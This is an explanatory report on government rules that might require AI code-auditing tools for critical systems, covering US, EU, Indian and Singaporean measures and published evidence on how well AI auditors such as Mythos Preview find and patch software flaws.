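# Government mandates to use AI security tools on critical systems

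## What do governments already require, and what would an AI mandate add?

A government mandate to use AI security tools would legally require the organisations responsible for critical systems to use an AI model to search their software for flaws and to fix any they find, with consequences for those that fail to comply. Critical systems, which laws often call critical infrastructure, are those whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. They include power, water, banking, hospitals and much of public administration. Most of them run on software that someone else wrote.

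Requiring AI security tools became a practical question in 2026. AI models had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws that they set off a scramble to find and patch them before malicious actors could use them, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The US government responded with an executive order, a directive to federal agencies and a national clearinghouse for reports of flaws. Financial regulators in India issued advisories. Older and broader laws, above all in the European Union, already require companies to deal with flaws in their software but let them choose how.

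### Flaws, patches and the tools that find them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. For example, a program might set aside memory for a twenty-character name but copy in whatever it receives without checking the length. Ordinary users never notice, but an attacker who sends two thousand characters can overwrite the memory next to it and, with some skill, may make the machine run the attacker's own instructions. The fix may be one added line that checks the length. The vendor, the company that writes or sells the software, sends out the fix as a patch, a small change to a program already in use.

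The operator is the hospital or water company that runs the program. It can install a patch, switch a machine off or disconnect it from the internet, but it can rarely see or change the vendor's source code. Vendors build on open-source packages, which anyone may reuse and volunteers often maintain, so one flaw can appear in thousands of products whose vendors didn't write the faulty code.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers learn of before the vendor has a patch, so called because the vendor has had zero days to fix it. The danger continues after the patch is published, because attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out what changed, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that AI now lets attackers build a working attack, or exploit, for a newly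 discovered flaw within minutes. In March 2026, the security firm Mandiant reported that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

Before AI models, programmers had two main automatic ways to look for flaws. Static analysis examines code without running it and flags patterns that often go wrong, such as a copy without a length check. It covers a lot of code quickly but raises many false alarms. Fuzzing runs the program on malformed input, often millions of variations, and watches for crashes. A crash is good evidence of a real fault, but a fuzzer finds only the faults its inputs reach.

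In AI code auditing, an AI model searches for flaws in software, usually as an agent that can run programs. The model reads the code, picks out something that looks wrong, writes an input meant to trigger the fault, and runs the program to see whether it misbehaves as predicted. If it does, the model can draft a patch and try the same input again. Because the model can follow what a program is supposed to do, it can also catch faults that cause no crash, such as a payment system that lets people cancel transfers without checking that they made them. People still have to decide which reports are real and which to fix first, a step known as triage. They then have to write the fix, test it, and install it on every machine that runs the software, which is known as remediation.

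### How hard a government can push

Governments have several instruments short of a mandate. The weakest is guidance, which companies can legally ignore. On 15 July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber agency, joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and British, Dutch and Japanese cyber agencies in issuing guidance on good security practice, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). A pledge is slightly stronger because companies sign it publicly. CISA has run one for software vendors since 2024.

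A subsidy changes what an organisation can afford. Cybersecurity Dive describes a draft House bill under which CISA would award grants to American developers of critical open-source packages. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from September 2026, would fund a $100 million pilot. Even if Congress passes them, these bills would change nothing for a power company that declines the money.

Under a purchasing condition, the government buys only from sellers that meet a standard. An order to agencies goes further by compelling them to act, but it applies only inside government. Presidents have used such orders for other technical changes, including the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

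The last kind of mandate is a duty on private operators or vendors, backed by fines or loss of a licence. Such duties are fairly common in cybersecurity. American power companies must assess new security patches for their most important systems at least every 35 days, under standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes and a federal regulator approves. According to DSCI (2026), Indian banks must assess critical and internet-facing systems for vulnerabilities at least every six months. At least once a year, they must also run penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, on critical systems that customers use. They must use independent, qualified auditors and meet set deadlines for fixing the problems those auditors find.

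These instruments are listed only roughly in order of strength. A cloud company with many government customers may fear losing its federal certification far more than a modest fine.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where a statute already gives the government power over them. This order does not use any such power to require companies to adopt security tools.

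Section 1 attributes American leadership in AI partly to the refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and it promises to secure government and private systems by "working collaboratively with the private sector".

Section 2 sets out the defensive programme, mostly with a 30-day deadline. The bodies in charge of national security systems and military networks must give priority to cyber defence. CISA must issue binding directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems, establish or expand federal programmes that enhance AI-enabled defensive tools, and "facilitate access" to security tools for agencies, states, local authorities and small operators, namely rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. None of these recipients has to accept the tools, which may include the strongest AI models where appropriate.

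The same section orders the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is to find and confirm vulnerabilities, coordinate fixes, and coordinate scanning so that teams do not interfere with each other. The White House budget office must also check whether existing grant programmes can fund work on AI vulnerability detection, and the government's personnel office must expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

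Section 3 requires agencies to build a classified test of how capable a model is at cyber operations. The head of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Under a closing clause, the section cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence for AI models. These provisions matter for a tool mandate because the abilities that make a model dangerous in an attacker's hands also make it a strong auditing tool. The government could learn early which models are best at finding flaws, and could help decide which hospitals or banks get them first.

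Under Section 4, the Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Two of the standard clauses in Section 5 also matter here. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a rural hospital that never receives the promised access has no claim. Agencies must also carry out the order with the money Congress has already given them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that nobody had explained how the wider offer of tools to states and localities would be paid for.

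The Congressional Research Service also sees a risk that the voluntary review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. So the government has been willing to compel limits on the supply of these models, while leaving their defensive use voluntary.

### BOD 26-04: deadlines for flaws already known

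The order's call for binding directives led to one eight days later. A binding operational directive is a compulsory instruction to federal agencies. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), federal law lets the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, issue these directives and requires civilian agencies to comply. The directives don't apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems.

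BOD 26-04, dated 10 June 2026, updates an earlier directive on internet-facing systems and the 2021 directive that created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA (2026) describes the new directive as a way to fix high-risk flaws quickly while putting off low-risk ones. One reason it gives is that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched machines.

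Four yes-or-no questions determine how fast an agency must act. Can outsiders reach the system over a public network? Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can an attacker automate every step of the attack, from finding the target to breaking in? And does success give the attacker total control, or only partial? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, works out all sixteen combinations. They fit into a small grid:

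| System and attack | Not in catalogue, partial control | Not in catalogue, total control | In catalogue, partial control | In catalogue, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
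| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

The forensic check looks for signs that an intruder got in before the patch was applied. Any flaw in the catalogue has a deadline of two weeks or less. By contrast, a flaw that would give an attacker full control of a machine can wait for the next scheduled rebuild if outsiders cannot reach the system, the attack cannot be automated and nobody has yet exploited the flaw. Some security managers will dislike that, but CISA chose it deliberately to concentrate effort on more urgent flaws.

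CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every flaw with a CVE number, the identifier that a flaw normally receives in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The directive is workable because the agency itself has to answer only the question about exposure. But the grid covers only flaws that somebody has already found and published. If an AI audit of an agency's own payroll program found a previously unknown flaw, the agency would have no entry to look up. CISA's list of key actions includes tagging exposed systems, allowing CISA to scan them and confirming their internet addresses every quarter, but not searching code for new flaws, with AI or otherwise.

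Agencies had until 7 August 2026 to change their policies and must start working to the deadlines by 7 December. The directive does not apply to contractors, but Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that CISA told agencies to review their contracts with the firms that support or run their systems. For everyone else the directive amounts to guidance, and CISA's acting director strongly encouraged all partners to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

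One group of private companies did face a mandate. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies the cloud services that US agencies may use. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new rules on detecting, evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities would become mandatory for every certified service on 7 December 2026. It had planned to enforce them from 1 June 2027, with a grace period until the start of 2028. A supplier that misses the new deadline may keep its certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, and then loses it.

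Because of AI, FedRAMP's rules are stricter than CISA's in one respect. Suppliers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary. This assumption shortens some deadlines in the grid of deadlines. For example, the deadline for a catalogued flaw that gives partial control of an exposed system falls from 14 days to 3. The rules are looser in another respect, since a supplier that reduces the danger by other means, such as making the flaw unreachable from the internet, need not fully repair it. FedRAMP's notice requires a result within a set time, so a supplier that achieved it with conventional scanners and diligent staff would comply.

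### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse that the executive order called for by 2 July 2026. The administration announced its launch in mid-July. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury is an unusual choice to handle software flaws. Part of the reason, according to Cybersecurity Dive, is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding flaws caused much of the year's alarm.

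Vulnerability reports enter through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre, CERT/CC, already ran for this purpose. Software removes duplicates, checks whether each flaw is real and ranks it. CERT/CC's analysts handle the reports that need their attention through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and allowing time for a patch before the flaw becomes public. The clearinghouse is then supposed to tell operators which patches to install first. Someone can decline at each point: a researcher may report straight to the vendor, as most do, the vendor may be slow, and a private operator may not install the patch.

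The White House (2026) said at launch, without giving figures, that Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and rank vulnerabilities from across industries and to coordinate the checking of scans. In mid-August Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create, and in early September Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described it as still ramping up. None of these accounts gives the number of flaws confirmed or patched. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury needed to set a baseline immediately, or nobody would ever know whether the programme had helped.

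Moussouris saw real value in a clearinghouse that would confirm findings before they reached the software's maintainers and send fixes to everyone affected. But it can prevent duplicate scanning only among those who join, and CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also thought that the Treasury lacked the trust that CERT/CC and CISA have built with researchers over decades. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* adds that the US government and most private organisations still lack basic internal processes for handling flaws.

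Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, saw no need for the programme. He argued that Congress had given CISA the job of coordination, and that the government should restaff the agency, which the administration had cut back. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, thought the worry about sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense was already a bit outdated, because organisations had become much better at using the models. He thought the government could be useful later in the process, by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

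Some of these critics have a commercial interest. Corridor sells security for AI-written code, and Chainguard runs one of several private coordination projects. IBM and Red Hat run another, as does the Linux Foundation. The complaint about capacity is harder to discount, since the Congressional Research Service had pointed out the missing budget before the launch. Another worry is that a central store of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target.

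It is still unclear whether companies will share what they find. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that industry participation could be one of the biggest challenges. Companies want legal protection before they give the government a list of their weaknesses. The main law providing it, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The law firm Wiley Rein advised participants to look for protection in contract terms if the act lapsed.

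American states have also mostly chosen support and recommendations over mandates. Wiley Rein lists a Californian programme, announced on 10 August 2026, to support the defence of state systems and critical infrastructure. New York's financial regulator has recommended that the firms it supervises review whether they need to detect and fix flaws faster.

### European duties on vendors and operators

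The European Union has gone much further in compelling private companies, and it has done so with separate laws for vendors and operators.

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers makers of most products with software that are sold in the EU, except in sectors such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules. Manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of each product's components, test and review its security regularly, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Under the timetable as adopted, the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever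 is higher.

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, covers operators in eighteen sectors, including energy, water, health, banking and public administration. Member states had to pass national laws to implement it by 17 October 2024, but many were late. Operators must manage their cyber risks with measures that include handling vulnerabilities when they buy, develop and maintain systems. For the most important operators, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of turnover. A separate regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has also applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Their testing programmes should provide for tests such as source code reviews "where feasible".

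These laws let companies choose their own security methods. The Cyber Resilience Act bars manufacturers from selling products with *known* exploitable flaws, which is easier to comply with if they don't look hard for flaws. The Act's requirement to test regularly counteracts this, but how thorough the tests must be depends on standards and on the regulators who apply them. AI auditing might therefore enter European law without a new statute. NIS2 requires operators to take account of the state of the art, and a regulator could decide that a company that never ran an AI audit had fallen behind it. That interpretation would have to survive a court challenge, and regulators would apply it more often after a breach than before one.

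Britain still relies mainly on 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend those rules to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' IT. Like the EU's rules, it regulates the risk and lets companies choose their own tools.

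### India and Singapore

Of these governments, India has come closest to telling private firms to audit with AI, in one sentence from its securities regulator, SEBI. On 5 May 2026, SEBI sent its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) to stock exchanges, brokers, mutual funds and other regulated firms, naming Claude Mythos in the subject line as a source of risk. In an annex, SEBI tells firms to carry out vulnerability assessments using conventional and suitable AI-based tools "where possible", regularly or continuously, in line with its existing cybersecurity framework. It also tells them to prepare a long-term plan for using AI to detect and mitigate threats.

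It is unclear how binding the SEBI document is. SEBI issued it as a circular under its statutory powers, and it attaches to a framework that firms must follow. But the document calls itself an advisory, and SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha* site, which has entries as late as November 2026, lists it under advisories, not circulars. The words "where possible" leave a firm room to explain why it used no AI tool. The advisory sets no date for the first AI assessment and names no penalty for omitting one. It may still carry considerable weight in practice, because SEBI can make things difficult for firms that ignore it.

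The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, issued advisories to commercial banks on 27 April 2026 and to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. According to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), they call for faster vulnerability assessment and patching of critical and exposed systems, up-to-date lists of software components, and formal approval whenever a firm leaves a flaw unrepaired. All About Fintech (2026), a newsletter, goes further and interprets the RBI's position as expecting institutions to test their own defences with capable AI models. KPMG's summary supports a more cautious reading, because the clause on AI tools for security work restricts their use to approved arrangements, with safeguards that fit the sensitivity of the data. A bank that sends its source code to an outside AI service may assess its vulnerabilities faster but give its supervisor a new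 concern about data protection.

Singapore has imposed new requirements on critical systems, but the accounts cited here describe mandates for governance and certification, not for AI tools. Its Cyber Security Agency issued an updated code for the owners of critical information infrastructure on 29 July 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA Issues Updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2026) identifies two new requirements, which are board-level accountability and certification of owners and their auditors at the highest tier of a national scheme. That tier requires preparedness in 22 domains, according to Singapore Law Watch (2026), and owners have until the end of 2027 to obtain the certification for the ordinary business systems that support their operations. AI was part of the reason for the change. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's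 *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated* (2026) cites frontier models that help attackers discover vulnerabilities faster.

### What is missing from present rules

As of early December 2026, none of the American, European or Indian rules above requires anyone to audit code with AI, though SEBI's advisory comes closest. A regulator in another country, or a sector supervisor writing privately to its banks, may have gone further. The rules differ mainly in whom they bind and whether they require anyone to look for unknown flaws.

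| Rule | Whom it binds | Must anyone look for unknown flaws? | Place of AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | US federal agencies | The clearinghouse must, with volunteers | On offer to operators |
| BOD 26-04 | US civilian agencies | No, it sets deadlines for known flaws | None required |
| Gold Eagle | No private company | Only those who choose to | Used to sort reports |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with software | Yes, through regular testing | Method left open |
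| NIS2 | Operators in eighteen sectors | In general terms, as part of managing risk | Method left open |
| SEBI advisory | Indian securities firms, as an advisory | Yes, through regular assessment | "Where possible" |

Existing requirements could leave an unknown flaw in an American water utility's control software undetected. BOD 26-04 does not cover the flaw, because the utility is private or municipal and the flaw has no CVE number. CISA may help the utility get an AI tool, but the utility can decline, and if it accepts, it probably has no source code for the tool to analyze. Gold Eagle will learn of the flaw only if a third party finds it and chooses to report it there. If the vendor also sells the product in Europe, then from December 2027 it must test the product regularly, by any method it can justify. An attacker with a strong model faces none of these obstacles, except that working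 without the source code is harder for the attacker too.

An AI mandate would require someone to search for vulnerabilities with AI tools. In most cases that would have to be the vendor, which has the code and can change it. The operator would be responsible for demanding the results and installing the patches. If the duty fell on the operator alone, it would mostly produce external scans of equipment and reports about software the operator cannot repair.

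In the United States such a duty would also need a stronger legal basis than Executive Order 14409. The water sector shows the risk of relying on existing powers. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency used its existing powers to tell states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of public water systems. Three states sued, a federal appeals court put the instruction on hold, and the agency withdrew it that October.

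## Do AI code-auditing tools work well enough to be required?

Requiring AI code audits would help only if the audits found real flaws and someone fixed them. There is now strong evidence that AI tools find real flaws in widely used software with available source code, but fixing those flaws is going much less well.

### How an audit runs

The people running an audit first give the model a copy of the source code on an isolated machine, where it can build and run the program without touching any live system. They usually build the program with a sanitizer, a debugging tool that stops the program as soon as it uses memory that does not belong to it. Software called a harness gives the model its files, tools and instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a harness to security teams. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the harness helps the model map the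 code, start extra copies of itself to scan separate parts, sort the findings and write reports.

If the program displays medical scans that arrive over a hospital's network, the model starts where outside data enters and follows it through the code. Anthropic points out that conventional tools mostly look for known patterns. The model can look for something the code relies on but never checks. For example, a scan file might state the image's width, and a later function might use that number without checking it.

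This gives the model a hypothesis it can test. It writes a small file with a false width, runs the program and reads the sanitizer's output. If the program runs without error, the model revises the idea or drops it. Some faults, such as a missing permission check, cause no crash, so the test must show the forbidden result, for example one patient's login opening another patient's record. Anyone who doubts the finding can rerun the test, which isn't possible with a bare warning from a pattern-matching tool.

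Judging severity is harder because it depends on facts outside the faulty lines, such as whether a stranger can send the program a file, whether the fault appears under normal settings, and what an attacker would gain. The model's severity rating is therefore often a guess.

Finally, the model drafts a patch, reruns the file that triggered the fault, and runs the program's own tests to check that nothing else broke. Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, gives each finding a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. SecurityWeek reports that a person must approve the fix before deployment.

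### From a contest to Firefox

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether software could find and patch flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of open-source C and Java code in which the organisers had planted flaws. To score, a system generally had to supply an input that triggered the flaw, and its patch had to stop the fault without breaking the program. Together the teams found 54 planted flaws, patched 43 of them, and missed others. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11. The organisers knew where they had planted flaws, so they could count the ones the systems missed, which is rarely possible with real software.

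OpenAI reported that Aardvark, the auditing agent it launched in October 2025, found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. That month Google said its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 human-reviewed security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Amazon and Microsoft run agents on their own code, according to TechInformed. These figures come from models that are now at least a year old.

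The UK AI Security Institute tests a related skill, whether a model can carry out an entire attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range. One range imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, and the other imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, according to an institute finding that Anthropic reported in May 2026. This is good evidence that attackers will have capable tools. But the tests don't measure the false-positive rate of code audits, and a model can break into an industrial network without finding a new flaw in a controller's code.

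The best-documented use of AI code auditing on a single product is on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. In early 2026 Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search its code, and the model found its first flaw within 20 minutes, according to SC Media. Anthropic submitted 112 reports in two weeks, with minimal test cases that let Mozilla's staff quickly reproduce each fault. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that 22 of them were security flaws, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity.

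Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla patched in Firefox 150 that April. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official advisory credits Claude with only three CVE records, and infers that many of the 271 were minor. That inference is shaky because Mozilla usually groups memory faults it finds internally under a single record. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271, but nobody had, even though Firefox is one of the most closely examined programs in the world. The total includes only flaws that Mozilla accepted, so it doesn't show how many false alarms its engineers had to discard.

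### What a 94% confirmation rate measures

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could search their own software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Outsiders cannot check most of these results, because the partners keep their findings private.

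Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and had covered more than a thousand by May. Here outsiders can check more. Anthropic publishes running totals and a coded fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so that anyone can later confirm that the details match. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
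| Candidates that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, so the false-positive rate was about 6%. But they had checked only 17% of the candidates, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the rate doesn't measure accuracy among the other 83%. Anthropic prioritizes high- and critical-severity findings, so the sample isn't random. Real bugs also count as confirmed even if somebody had already reported them or the maintainer does not intend to fix them.

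The security company VulnCheck is among Project Glasswing's harshest critics. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counts about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and asks how the confirmation rate could have risen in the meantime. The rate rose partly because duplicates count as valid. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Bruce Schneier, a security writer who sells no rival scanner, also criticized the project. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he found something "fishy" in the low share of patched flaws in the May figures and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details.

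A test on curl, a free program for moving data across networks with billions of installations, helps to explain what the rate leaves out. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects sent curl's maintainers 45 reported vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

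Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described something wrong with the code, close to the outside firms' 94%, but only 11% described a security flaw. The first Firefox round was similar: nearly all of the 112 reports led to a fix, and about a fifth counted as security flaws. Both projects are unusual in having had years of expert scrutiny, which leaves fewer serious flaws to find, and curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. A neglected program might yield a much higher share of security flaws.

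The models also overrate severity. When outside firms checked findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, they agreed with the rating in 62% of cases. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. If a law based repair deadlines on the tool's own ratings, companies would rush to repair many flaws that could wait.

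Scans also miss flaws, and nobody has measured how many they miss in real software. An early Mythos scan of curl, which Stenberg described in May, produced five "confirmed" findings, but only one proved to be a real vulnerability, and it was low-severity. In October, Stenberg (2026) credited the security company Aisle with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year in *A curl audit by Aisle*. Aisle's engineers had used AI tools and checked the results themselves, and one of their audits led to 24 of the CVE records. Some of these flaws may have come from newer code, but a large share were probably there in May. A vendor that ran only the Mythos scan would still have met a simple duty to scan.

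### The people who read the reports

For most of 2025, the main complaint about AI auditing was that it produced nonsense. Strangers asked chatbots to find flaws in open-source projects and submitted the answers, hoping for a reward. Some reports to curl described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that this did so much damage because plausible reports take almost no effort to generate but time and money to disprove.

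Stenberg asked people reporting flaws in curl to declare their use of AI, but after three or four honest answers they stopped admitting it. Banned reporters opened new accounts. Public shaming worked a little, according to LWN. In January 2026 curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws.

The reports improved within months. By April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, at least matching the 2024 level. By October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports in the previous few months had involved AI, and most were accurate, though much too long. They usually included a test that reproduced the problem, which used to take reporters a lot of work.

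Accurate reports take longer to handle than nonsense ones. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of talk slides, says that understanding a report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability takes hours to days. The fix itself is usually quick. AI patches have helped only somewhat. In the November batch, a few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to write the fix, and eleven of the reported bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them.

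In late October, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Because of this volume, the project has since 26 October asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and has kept only the worst ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, called this a survival strategy for overloaded maintainers. The team accepted that attackers can now read about minor flaws before a patch exists.

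Other projects are struggling too. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports much of the world's JavaScript software, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to let people rest. It still published 34 CVE records in September, its highest monthly total so far. Gascón (2026) adds in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the triage and patching in that field. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

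### Where the evidence is thin

A mandate for critical infrastructure would cover much software that is very different from Firefox or curl. Few results have been published on four kinds of it, and there is reason to expect the tools to work less well on each.

Industrial control code may be harder for AI tools to audit than ordinary software. The controllers that open valves and trip breakers often run programs in specialised languages such as ladder logic, which resembles a wiring diagram. Little of this code is public, so models have had less of it to learn from. Testing a suspected flaw may also require the physical controller or a good simulation of the plant around it. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes a high-severity one in open62541, an open-source implementation of OPC UA, a protocol that industrial machines use to exchange data. That is encouraging, but open62541 is written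 in C, like much ordinary software, so the finding is limited evidence that the tools work on controller programs.

The second is software that customers receive only in compiled form, as machine instructions without the names and comments that help a reader. Most operators are in this position. Models can work with tools that reconstruct approximate source code. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, some of which are not open source. Anthropic didn't say how often findings in compiled code proved correct, and the 94% figure covers only open-source projects.

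Many banks and government offices still run decades-old COBOL programs on mainframes, but the AI Cyber Challenge covered only C and Java. Good results in those languages may carry over to COBOL, but an auditor of a COBOL pension system also has to build a safe copy of the mainframe environment to confirm any findings.

Design flaws are the hardest to deal with because the code may contain no mistake. Devices that use Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979, accept commands from any machine that can reach them because the protocol's designers included no way to verify the sender. A program that implements Modbus perfectly has this weakness, and the usual remedy is to protect the network around it or replace the protocol. About seven in ten of the CVE records on Anthropic's list concern memory faults, which a sanitizer can confirm automatically. The rest include faulty certificate checks and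 login bypasses, so the models also catch logic errors. Stenberg's slides describe AI as good at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context."

These are gaps in the published evidence, and models have improved so quickly that a result from April may already understate what current ones can do. A regulator could close some of the gaps cheaply by planting flaws in a test controller or a COBOL program, as DARPA did with open-source code, and publishing what each tool found and missed.

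### How many patches arrive, and how fast

Anthropic argued in May that the bottleneck in software security had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Its own figures fit that claim. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws reported by then, and by November they had patched 629 of 5,087 flaws of all severities, or about 12%.

VulnCheck makes the gap between candidate flaws and patches look worse by counting only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Those entries rose by 15 between early September and early November. Anthropic's wider count, which includes fixes by maintainers who never replied, still rose by only 208, to 629, while the models produced nearly 12,000 more candidates. Some reports were only days old, and disclosure rules commonly allow 90 days for a fix, so the share patched should rise.

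Companies that own their code do better at patching. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to customers repairing their own software rather than going through volunteers. Mozilla likewise had staff, a test system and control over its own releases. For such firms, finding more vulnerabilities leads fairly directly to more secure software.

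The patch then has to reach the machines that run the software. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announces the company's yearly study of data breaches, reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. This was the first time in the study's 19 years that exploited flaws were a more common way in than stolen passwords and other credentials. According to CyberScoop's report on the study, more than 13,000 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43. In most cases a patch already existed.

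Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records over four yearly reports. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% of cases seem likely to stay open indefinitely. CISA's June directive gives federal agencies between three and 14 days to fix flaws on that list.

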